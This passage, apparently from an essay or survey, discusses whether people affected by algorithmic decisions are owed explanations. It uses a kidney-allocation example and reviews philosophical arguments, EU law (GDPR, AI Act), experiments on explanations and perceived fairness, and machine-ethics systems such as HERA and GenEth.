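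Hospitals and companies can sometimes avoid the problem by giving AI a smaller role. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims with a high enough score. Employees assess the rest without AI and end up paying many of them, so any rejection comes from a person. In another of his examples, a system suggests tests that would help establish whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and doctors make the diagnosis from the results. Nobody needs to explain the model to justify the rejection or the diagnosis, because a person made each decision and can explain it.

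The insurer's solution won't work for allocating kidneys. An insurer can pay one customer's claim without rejecting another's, but when a hospital lets a model make the easy offers, each offer denies that kidney to everyone else on the list.

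## What people affected by a decision are owed

The kidney patient may ask the hospital what produced her score of 70, or what she could do to get an offer next time. She may also say that the refusal was wrong and ask the hospital to change it. Wachter and colleagues had all three requests in mind when they proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, but answering one request often doesn't answer another.

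### Getting a different result and challenging this one

Recourse is a person's ability to get a different decision by changing something about herself or her situation. Contestability is her ability to challenge the decision on its merits and have it changed. A counterfactual explanation mainly helps with recourse. If the hospital tells the patient that she would have had an offer in a district with good follow-up care, she learns that she could get one by moving, if she can afford to. But she objects to the hospital holding the clinics near her home against her, and the explanation doesn't justify that.

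The advice may not even be good. She could register at a cousin's address in a well-served district without moving. Her score would rise to 90, but her chances of getting follow-up care would stay the same.

A patient can also have grounds to challenge a decision but no recourse. The patient coded (1,0,0), who has waited a long time but doesn't have a high expected benefit, scores 60. Only a high expected benefit would get her an offer, and she can't raise her expected benefit herself. She can still argue that the doctors misread her tests.

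The information a patient needs to challenge a decision depends on what she thinks went wrong. If the hospital recorded the wrong district, a list of the inputs is enough to show the error. If someone miscalculated her score, she needs the formula. If she thinks the formula is unjust, she needs the hospital's reasons for it, which a counterfactual doesn't include. Maxwell and Dumas conclude in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) that people need both local and global explanations to challenge decisions effectively, whether a public authority or a company made them. The kidney patient could use a local explanation to check her own case and a global one to see how the hospital treats patients like her.

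### Self-advocacy

Philosophers disagree about whether people affected by a decision have a moral right to an explanation. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh argues that they do. She begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can't follow them or show that the accusation is mistaken. Vredenburgh sees something similar in Washington, D.C., where schools fired teachers based on a complex, proprietary scoring model called IMPACT, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why.

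In her terms, Josef K. and the teachers lacked informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan one's conduct around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes and unfairness. She regards a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit has to protect a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks informed self-advocacy is weighty enough in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, which surely include a hospital that controls the supply of kidneys.

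Vredenburgh wants people to have the rules and general causal knowledge, such as what makes borrowers repay their loans, so that they can plan. She distinguishes this causal knowledge, which can help someone become a better borrower, from counterfactuals about a model, which may help them improve only their score. For accountability, she wants people to have a normative explanation, consisting of the relevant rule and the main reasons for applying it.

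Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence that something is wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs that he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have known that they had grounds for one. Similarly, a woman who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score can't argue that credit scores are a poor sign of trustworthiness unless she knows that the employer was using hers as one.

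The main difficulty is that an explanation simple enough for most people may be wrong about a complex model, while an accurate one tailored to each person may be too expensive. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers need only describe their rules at a high level, and that people should have free access to experts who can help them use the description. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

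Knowing the general rule behind a decision is sometimes enough to contest it. An Australian welfare algorithm checked for overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Once campaigners publicised this method, people with seasonal work could show that their debt notices were wrong without learning anything more about how the algorithm had handled their own files.

That worked because the algorithm applied one simple, mistaken step to everybody. For a neural network, the high-level rules would have to come from a simpler model that approximates it and may be wrong about the person asking. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems allow only abstract and slightly inaccurate explanations. She would rule out such a system if it imposes serious harms or distributes entitlements and people have no chance to understand how to comply with its rules. She leaves more room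 for abstract explanations when a system distributes benefits. It isn't obvious which standard should apply to kidney offers. An offer is a benefit, but a patient who may die without a transplant would hardly accept a vaguer explanation for that reason.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* raises the more general doubt that the explanations people have moral reasons to want may be impossible to extract from automated systems. It recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the American health-care algorithm that way. But comparing outcomes across thousands of patients wouldn't show the kidney patient whether the hospital had recorded the wrong district for her.

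### Due consideration

A judge who decides on bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if she tells him about the coin. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) use this example in *What we owe to decision-subjects* to argue that disclosure is not enough and that decision-makers owe people due consideration, which means deciding by a procedure that responds properly to each person's moral claims. They doubt that duties to disclose are widespread, and say that employers arguably have no moral duty to explain the logic of their hiring decisions to applicants.

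They argue that relying on a black box often makes it harder to give people due consideration. The model may have learned accidental patterns that nobody notices, as when a résumé-screening tool learned to favour applicants named Jared. It may also use evidence that the decision-maker must ignore, such as race. Even a rule that affects almost nobody can matter. If a model rated everyone named Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend, courts would have a reason not to use it.

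A model can also leave out evidence that a person would consider. In another of their examples, a defendant has a long criminal record, but his neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have removed it. A risk model not designed to use such testimony will still rate him as dangerous. It would be unfair of the judge to follow the score, even if the model is highly accurate on average. An interpretable model could make the same mistake, but the judge could at least see that the score did not account for the tumour.

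Grant and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that human decision-makers are opaque too. They agree that human judgment is often biased and hard to inspect, but they count this as a reason against relying on people as well. Interpretable models often predict better than experts and about as well as black-box models, so decision-makers may be able to avoid relying on either opaque models or opaque human judgment.

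But a black box will sometimes be much more accurate, and refusing to use it will mean more missed diagnoses or more innocent people in detention. Grant and colleagues regard the duties they propose as strong reasons that others can outweigh, so they don't settle such cases in advance. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) likewise describes a prima facie duty to make algorithms explicable, which holds unless there are good enough reasons to override it, such as accuracy in diagnosis, speed in an emergency or the privacy of job applicants. Cheon adds that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept it.

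Another problem is that a hospital could give a patient due consideration but tell her nothing, so she couldn't know that it had. The hospital's staff can see exactly how the kidney formula works, yet they may still have counted her district twice. She has the strongest incentive to look for that mistake, but she can find it only if the hospital shows her the formula and how the doctors estimate her expected benefit. Due consideration may therefore require disclosure after all, as a way of catching the hospital's errors.

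### Public reason and legitimate power

Other arguments start from what those who hold power over citizens owe them. Reuben Binns argued in 2018 that organisations should be able to justify their algorithmic decisions by public reason, meaning principles that all reasonable citizens could accept despite their different moral and religious views. Seth Lazar's argument concerns publicity. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the public must be able to know how those with governing power use that power, and to challenge them if need be. Opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

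On either view, a public hospital couldn't hide its deduction for poor follow-up. It would have to defend the deduction with a reason that patients from badly served districts could also recognise, such as the need to make scarce kidneys last.

*No right to an explanation* denies that public reason supports a right to explanation in most cases. It also denies that people generally have a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. The second claim certainly doesn't follow from the first alone, because public reason applies most naturally to rules and institutions. Suppose the hospital publishes everything that Loi and colleagues' design publicity requires, including its goals, formula and error rates. It may then have justified its system to citizens without telling the patient anything about her own score. Her interest in finding mistakes in her file seems a better basis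 for demanding an explanation of that score than the legitimacy of the health service.

Public reason may also leave her complaint unresolved. Reasonable citizens could accept a formula with or without a 20-point deduction for poor follow-up. The hospital would still have to choose between the two by a procedure in which patients from her district have a say.

### Reciprocity

Brand and Nannini base the duty to explain on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's general view of moral duties. On this view, a person can demand something as a duty only if she accepts that the same duty would bind her in the other person's place. A business owner who insists that a bank employee judge her loan application on merit must accept that she would owe him the same if their roles were reversed. Both must recognise each other's position and share the reasons for the duty.

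An AI system can't change places with an applicant, so Brand and Nannini conclude that it can't take part in such a relationship. The employee can take part, but only if he has his own reasons for the decision, so they think he needs an explanation of the system's output.

They concede that this depends on the explanations being true, which is disputed for post hoc methods. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) objects that even accurate XAI outputs are the wrong kind of explanation. To explain a decision by someone's reasons, we must assume they have recognisable concerns and beliefs, an assumption that fails for black-box models. The paper recommends treating XAI outputs as causal explanations, because users who take them for reasons may expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily.

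The warning is sensible, but it doesn't defeat the argument from reciprocity. The employee can learn that a low income lowered the score without supposing that the model cared about income, and can then decide whether income is a good reason for a refusal. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* similarly argues that, in law, a system without motives could still produce reasons that justify a decision, and that only the quality of those reasons matters.

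A bigger gap is that the argument requires the employee to understand the output, but not to explain it to the applicant. Adding that he would want an explanation in her place wouldn't close the gap, because people want many things that others don't owe them. Brand and Nannini would also need something like Vredenburgh's account of why the interest in an explanation is important enough to create a duty to give one.

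### What European law requires

European law gives people more definite rights. Tech Policy Press's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* describes the right to an explanation as part of procedural fairness, along with due process, consistency and human oversight.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that people have explicitly agreed to. In these two cases, they can still insist that a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

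Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it may still apply to the kidney patient if the doctor who signs each refusal merely confirms the score. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether "meaningful information" includes an explanation of an individual decision. The Court addressed this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. A company that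 claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

A second model that wrote a persuasive argument for refusing the contract, as Muralidharan and Savulescu propose, wouldn't satisfy this duty by itself, because its argument might not describe how the first model actually used the customer's data. The law therefore requires the explanation to be faithful to some degree.

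The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The hospital could then perhaps meet its duty by telling the patient that she would have received an offer if her district had been different. This would at least show her what to contest. But Article 15 doesn't oblige the hospital to say why her district should count, so she would have to raise that question when she contests the decision.

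Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public services. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Whether "main elements" include the moral reasons for a rule is open to interpretation. Article 86 doesn't itself entitle her to have the decision changed.

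Under the Act, Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also delayed, because it is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same list of high-risk uses.

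### Whether XAI methods meet legal duties

A company that adopts an XAI method can't assume it has met these duties. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives separate requirements for XAI from data protection, from product safety and liability, and from fiduciary duties, which require people such as company directors to act in someone else's interest. An explanation that satisfies one area of law may therefore not satisfy another.

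The law does not always require explanations tailored to the individual. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* points out that an explanation may address a category such as the "average" patient. The paper compares the properties of XAI methods with those the AI Act requires and ranks the methods by their potential for compliance. This ranking can help a hospital choose a method, but it can't show that a particular patient will be able to use the resulting explanation to make her case.

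*The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed legal scholars explanations from current XAI methods. The scholars found shortcomings in how understandable the explanations were, what information they contained, and how well they would help people exercise their rights under the GDPR. Their attitudes ranged from sceptical to optimistic, though we can't infer from them how a court would rule. The study also highlights a conflict of interest between the organisation that provides an explanation and the person who receives it. The kidney hospital, for example, could choose a baseline that gives her district a Shapley value of zero, and she would then receive a true explanation that omitted her best ground for complaint.

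### Showing people the justification

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, propose telling people which norms and values guide a system, as well as how it works. They distinguish this from generating an argument for a single output. In their view, a justification should have four features:

- It is normative, so it states the values behind the system.
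- It is argumentative, so it includes the views of different parties.
- It is challengeable, so it invites opposition and doesn't claim the last word.
- It is relational, so it suits the relationship between the organisation and the person it addresses.

Kolářová and Schmude use the example of a system that the Austrian employment agency AMS planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work, so that counsellors could decide what support to offer. One information sheet gives points for and against the view that wrong classifications can harm the people concerned. Another lists the ethical principles that the agency gave for the system. They suggest that a further sheet could report whether the system meets those principles in practice.

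A hospital could give kidney patients a sheet on whether it is fair to deduct points for poor follow-up care. The sheet would state that transplants fail more often without follow-up, if the hospital has evidence for this, and that patients don't choose the clinics near their homes. It would also name someone with the power to review a refusal. A patient might still disagree with the deduction, but she would know the hospital's reasons for it and where to send her reply.

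People affected by a system can also help set its values in advance. Kolářová and Schmude describe a 2019 project in which members of a local community helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food and chose how to weigh factors such as income and travel time. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer have proposed extending such designs so that people can contest the norms themselves. The kidney patient could then argue against the 20-point deduction for everyone from a badly served district, as well as for a correction to her own score.

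Kolářová and Schmude want people to receive both an explanation and a justification. They warn that a justification alone can mislead, because an organisation could adjust it to please readers while its system discriminated. They also don't want the people harmed by bad systems to be responsible for policing them. The GDPR's cookie consent rules have shown that people readily give up their rights when exercising them is tedious. Institutions should check their own systems, and a person who suspects discrimination should have a simple way to trigger a review.

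Explanations and appeals also depend on each other. Vredenburgh notes that someone who knows why she lost a benefit can't use that knowledge without an appeals process, and that an appeals process is useless to people who can't tell whether to appeal. She adds that it is sometimes better to reduce people's need to argue for themselves, for instance by opening more routes to a scarce good. The hospital could arrange follow-up care for patients from badly served districts. The refused patient's P would then be 0, and she would score 90 without having to move or appeal.

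## How explanations change people's judgments of fairness and right

If the kidney patient stops complaining after the hospital sends her a letter explaining its refusal, the hospital may consider the letter a success. She may now feel that the refusal was fair, or she may accept it while still thinking it unfair, perhaps because she is too ill to fight. The letter may instead have helped her work out whether the hospital treated her rightly. A letter that does this should reassure her if the deduction for her district is sound and alarm her if the doctors counted her district twice.

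Researchers measure perceived fairness by asking people to rate decisions, and acceptance by observing whether people go along with a decision or recommendation. To test whether people can tell right decisions from wrong ones, researchers must show them both kinds and compare their responses. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### Feeling that a decision is fair

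For an early set of experiments, reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) invented cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, or had frozen a bank account. They wrote four kinds of explanation: a list of the inputs with their influence, a counterfactual, a similar past case, and statistics about people in the same demographic groups. In one similar-case explanation, a driver called Sarah learned that Claire, a customer like her, had later had an accident. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the process was fair, whether it considered appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the outcome.

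In the main online experiment, 325 people in the UK judged twelve cases each. Four groups of 65 each saw one kind of explanation throughout, and a fifth group saw none. The kind of explanation made little difference. Its effect on how fair people found the loan process was barely significant (p = 0.046) and, based on the published statistics, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in those ratings. Another 65 people saw four lenders or insurers refuse the same person, each with a different kind of explanation. In this group, the kind of explanation accounted for about 8% of the variation in the same ratings, and explanations by similar cases generally did worst. Real applicants rarely have four explanations to compare, so the first experiment is closer to their situation.

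Counterfactual explanations did better, but perhaps for a reason that has little to do with whether the decision was justified. In interviews with 19 people, one participant called a loan refusal fair partly because the applicant learned that another £2,000 of income would have been enough. He liked that the lender had offered a way to succeed next time. The explanation doesn't show that the lender had set the income requirement at the right level.

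Participants in these experiments judged invented cases in which other people were refused, and no real model produced the explanations. *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* also used a loan scenario, but varied human oversight and the chance to contest the decision as well as the explanation. Among its 267 participants, explanations improved ratings of how fairly the lender informed people, and a chance to contest the decision improved ratings of the procedure. There was no evidence that human oversight affected either rating. The kidney patient might therefore feel well informed once she has the formula, but still find the procedure unfair if she can't appeal. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also cites research in which explanations narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated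 and human decisions. This is welcome only if the automated decisions are about as fair as the human ones.

### Telling fair decisions from unfair ones

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether people notice unfairness that the researchers already knew about. They trained a simple model to predict whether American defendants would reoffend, using their age, criminal record and race. A second version used data processed to reduce racial bias, which changed the weight for race from 0.177 to −0.036. They also identified defendants for whom changing race alone would have reversed the first model's prediction. Then 160 online workers each rated the fairness of predictions for six defendants, including two from this group, on a seven-point scale. Each worker saw one of the four kinds of explanation that Binns and colleagues had used.

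On average, people rated the less biased model as fairer, and they gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race. The gap between ratings of race-dependent predictions and other predictions was larger with explanations of the individual case than with explanations of the whole model, but only the contrast between counterfactuals and lists of input weights was clearly significant (p = 0.02). This is probably because the counterfactual stated outright that the model would have made a different prediction about a man called Nolan if he had been white, while participants who saw a list of weights had to work this out themselves.

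But a third of the participants, who had the same information as everyone else, considered it fair, or at least not unfair, to use race for such predictions. They didn't rate the biased model as less fair than the corrected one.

Dodge and colleagues had expected counterfactual explanations to be especially good at exposing race-dependent predictions by the uncorrected model, but they found a significant effect only after they added people's views on race and on machine learning to the analysis (p = 0.03, compared with 0.66 before). Their experiment also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much any of the four kinds of explanation helped.

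Explanations rarely reveal a fault as plainly as Nolan's did. Usually, people see which inputs mattered and have to infer whether the output is wrong. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) studied this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 online participants to decide whether 14 short biographies described professors or teachers, with an AI system's recommendation for each. The system got six wrong, labeling three women who were professors as teachers and three men who were teachers as professors.

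One group saw only the recommendations. The other two groups also saw words highlighted by LIME, each from a different model, though both models made identical recommendations. One model relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife". On a five-point scale, participants rated the first model's fairness 3.53 on average and the second's 2.54, a difference of about one standard deviation. Both models made the same mistakes about the same people, so someone who cares only about results has no reason to prefer either.

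The explanations didn't help participants find the model's mistakes. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with explanations that showed job-related words, and 58.0% with explanations that showed gendered words. These differences were not significant (p = 0.26). If participants had followed every recommendation, they would have been right 57% of the time. Those who considered the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who considered it fairest. But the additional overrides replaced correct recommendations about as often as wrong ones.

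The explanations did change who was misclassified. Without explanations, participants wrongly classified 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, but only 21.9% of the men. When the explanations highlighted gendered words, this gap shrank from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, because participants made the mistake less often about women and more often about men. When the explanations highlighted job-related words, the gap grew. Participants who saw gendered words had merely become more reluctant to call a woman a teacher, so a company that measured only the gap might wrongly conclude that highlighting these words had taught its recruiters to recognise unfair recommendations. It may still be fairer for men and women to share the errors more equally, but defending that view requires a moral argument about how to distribute errors.

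Schoeffer and colleagues deliberately used models simple enough for LIME to describe faithfully, so this result isn't due to unfaithful explanations. Professional recruiters might do better than the lay participants, and a system that gets six of 14 biographies wrong is unusually poor. The researchers also didn't ask the group without explanations how fair the model was, so the experiment can't show whether job-related words made the model seem fairer than no explanation would have. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that gendered words made overrides 4.5 percentage points more likely than job-related words did, so a large difference in perceived fairness came with a modest difference in behaviour.

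Research on other tasks gives little reason to expect better results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments on AI-assisted decisions and reports that explanations often failed to help people follow good recommendations and reject bad ones, though they did help in some studies. Simply providing an explanation can increase trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a randomised experiment in which people relied more on incorrect recommendations when the explanations included examples, even though the examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

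### Accepting a decision that one disagrees with

These experiments all used descriptive explanations. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* compares such explanations with justifications, using robots that have to violate one norm to follow another. An explanation gives the robot's reason for acting, while a justification also identifies the norms and values the action upheld. In three experiments with 3,596 participants in total, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored trust in the robot more than explanations did, even among people who disagreed with what the robot had done. These people still blamed the robot but considered it generally capable of making trustworthy decisions.

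If this carries over to hospitals, a patient who learns what the 20-point deduction is for may still object to it but trust the hospital with her care. That would be good if the hospital deserved her trust. But a hospital that had counted her district twice could appeal to the same values, such as making scarce kidneys last, and might win back just as much trust. The finding may also not carry over, because someone who watches a robot break a norm has less to lose than someone who has been waiting for a kidney.

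People's acceptance of AI in moral matters also depends on its role. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered an AI that either made moral decisions or ensured that moral rules were followed. Their average preference for the AI was 46.9 for ensuring compliance and 34.5 for making decisions, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. People were also more likely to mention the AI's lack of ulterior motives when its role was compliance (35% compared with 18%). They are right that a kidney model has no motives of its own, but the people who choose its weights can have ulterior motives. The experiment varied the AI's role but not its explanations, so a justification might have changed these preferences.

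### Moral advice with and without reasons

The worry that a model's arguments could lead people to a wrong decision assumes that the arguments are what persuade them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this assumption with the dilemma of whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people. A 2023 study by the same researchers had found that ChatGPT's advice strongly influenced people's judgments of this case. Some of ChatGPT's answers were for sacrificing one person to save five and others were against it, although the questions differed only in wording.

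For the new experiment, the researchers took one answer on each side and made a second version of each that kept the advice but left out the argument. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. The table shows the percentage of participants who then judged it right to push the stranger.

| Adviser | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
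|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice had a very large effect in every row, but adding an argument made no significant difference for either adviser. The analysis covers 1,269 people, about 160 in each of the eight conditions, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points, though it is very unlikely to have missed one large enough to explain the influence of the advice.

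The arguments may still have affected how people felt about the advice. Those who followed ChatGPT rated its advice as more plausible when it came with an argument, with an average of 4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.49 without one. People who followed the advice also found the same words more plausible from ChatGPT than from the moral advisor, although they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma and afterwards rationalise having taken it. If so, a doctor who signs a refusal and calls the model's argument convincing might have signed it without the argument.

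Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found something different. At a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, they gave 165 people eighteen trolley-type dilemmas. A control group answered alone. The other groups first heard answers from four actors on a video call, from a supposed AI system, or from the same system with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. The AI's answers were recordings in a synthetic voice. On twelve of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against generally accepted moral norms.

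The researchers measured how far each person's answers were from a set of reference answers, with a smaller distance meaning more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. The effect of adding reasons was large (d = 0.80), but each group had only about forty people. The description of the measure is also confusing, because the reference answers reportedly come from the control group, but closeness to them can indicate conformity only if they are the answers in the script.

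The two experiments differ in ways that might explain the conflict. Krügel and colleagues had people read a single transcript and answer online, and advice without an argument was already so influential that an argument could add less. Venerina and colleagues had people listen to a voice through eighteen dilemmas and answer aloud after it spoke. A sentence about minimising harm may have made the voice seem more like a person whose opinion mattered.

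Neither result suggests that reasons protect people from bad moral advice. In the first experiment, people followed opposite recommendations about the same case whether or not they saw an argument. In the second, reasons seem to have drawn them further towards answers that most people would reject. But neither experiment compared sound arguments with unsound ones, so a hospital couldn't tell from them whether its doctors would spot a bad justification. Sam's loan refusal could be used to test this. Every participant would read that the bank refused him because his score was below 720, and half would also read that it accepted white applicants with 660. If both halves approved the refusal equally often, the stated reason would have kept people from noticing the double standard.

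## Systems designed to give moral reasons

Sam was told he was refused because his credit score was below 720, but the bank's model had not used that reason, so it could hide a double standard. Some researchers in machine ethics, a field that tries to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways, build systems that give the reasons they actually used. They write down moral principles and have a program derive its choice from them, so the steps that lead to the choice also form a moral argument for it. The argument may still be bad, but the program uses no other rule to make the choice.

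### Checking actions against principles

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library by Felix Lindner and others, checks whether an action satisfies a moral principle. A person writes a model of the situation, and the program tests whether the principle, written as a logical formula, holds in that model, as described in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018). In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney had HERA use the same formulas to find the reasons for its verdicts.

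Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, extended this approach to the plans of robots. Their example is the trolley problem, in which a train is heading for five people and a conductor can pull a lever to send it down a track where it will kill one. They give the deaths of the five a moral value of −5 and their survival +5, and the death of the one −1 and his survival +1. Two of their principles are:

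- Utilitarian: a plan is permissible if no reachable outcome has a higher total value than its own.
- Do-no-harm: a plan is permissible if, for every fact p in its outcome, Bad(p) → ¬Caused(p). In words, if p is bad, the plan didn't cause it.

A plan causes p if p holds at the end and one of the plan's actions has p among its listed effects. The two principles give opposite verdicts:

| Action | Total value | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm |
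|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 5 − 1 = 4 | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Refrain | −5 + 1 = −4 | Impermissible | Permissible |

To explain a verdict, the program looks for sufficient and necessary reasons. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict, and a necessary reason is one without which the verdict would change.

The only alternative to pulling the lever is refraining, so under the utilitarian principle the formula reduces to the comparison 4 ≥ −4. This comparison is sufficient for the permission, and it is also necessary, because pulling would be impermissible if its outcome were worse. If the conductor also had an emergency brake, the sufficient reason would consist of two comparisons, one with each alternative, and each would be necessary.

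Under the do-no-harm principle, an action is impermissible if it causes at least one bad fact. The sufficient reason against pulling the lever is therefore the pair {Bad(one dies), Caused(one dies)}. Each half is necessary, because pulling the lever would be permissible if the death weren't bad or if pulling didn't cause it. The program reports only the second half, that pulling the lever causes the death.

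When an action is wrong in more than one way, a reason can be sufficient to forbid it without being necessary. Suppose the diverted train would also destroy a house, which the model lists as bad. Either the death or the destruction is now enough to forbid pulling the lever, so neither is necessary on its own. To find what would have to change for pulling to be permissible, the program computes a smallest set that contains something from every sufficient reason. Here, pulling must cause neither the death nor the destruction. A conductor who heard only about the house might think that removing it would make pulling permissible.

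The conductor can also ask why he should refrain rather than pull the lever. The program then makes a plan that includes pulling it and compares the reasons for the two plans. In Krarup and colleagues' example, he first asks under the do-no-harm principle and is told that pulling the lever would cause a death. He asks again under utilitarianism, is told that saving five lives is better than saving one, agrees, and pulls the lever. Each answer is a valid argument from its principle, but the program gives him no reason to prefer one principle to the other.

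Krarup and colleagues also tested whether people could apply such reasons to a new case. They analysed the answers of 245 online participants, who read a robot's verdict on pulling the lever and a reason based on one of three principles. The third principle, a deontological one, forbids actions that are bad in themselves. Participants then predicted what the robot would think of pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. Both the utilitarian and the deontological groups had read that pulling the lever was permissible, but for different reasons: the utilitarian group read that it saves more lives, and the deontological group that it isn't inherently bad. The utilitarian group thought it significantly more likely that the robot would approve of pushing the man.

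Both groups had read the same verdict on the lever, so the difference must have come from the reasons. This result is better than most explanations achieved in the earlier tests of simulatability, although the principles were very simple and there was only one new case. Spelling out the alternative action as well had no significant effect.

### Learning duties from ethicists' verdicts

HERA needs someone to write the principle. Anderson and Anderson, in *GenEth*, instead infer it from ethicists' judgments about particular cases. Each case consists of two possible actions, with whole-number scores for how far each one satisfies or violates various duties. The ethicists state which action is preferable, and the program searches for a principle made up of clauses of the form

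prefer a₁ to a₂ if Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,

where Δdᵢ is the score of a₁ on duty i minus the score of a₂, and each v is a minimum that the program has to learn. One satisfied clause is enough. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe the search. It starts with every minimum at its lowest possible value and raises some of them until the principle accepts none of the preferences that the ethicists rejected, while still accepting all those they endorsed.

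Suppose an elderly patient refuses his medicine, and a care robot can either notify a nurse or leave him alone. The ethicists favour notifying the nurse when this scores 2 points better on preventing harm and 1 point worse on respecting autonomy. They oppose it when it scores only 1 point better on preventing harm and still 1 point worse on autonomy. The program could separate the two cases by raising the minimum for preventing harm to 2 and leaving the minimum for autonomy unchanged. The robot would then notify the nurse whenever this scores at least 2 points better on preventing harm, however badly it intrudes on the patient. The ethicists never endorsed that, but they can read the resulting clause, notice the problem and add a case that corrects it.

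Anderson and Anderson's care robot chooses among six actions, such as reminding a patient to take medicine or charging its battery. A decision tree converts ten yes/no observations into scores on seven duties, and the learned principle then ranks the actions. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that GenEth can explain a choice by reporting how two options compared on each ethical feature and referring to the principle.

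The method uses only cases in which ethicists agree on the relevant duties, the scores and the preferable action. It would therefore have few cases to learn from on a disputed question such as the kidney hospital's 20-point deduction.

### Arguments that attack and defend one another

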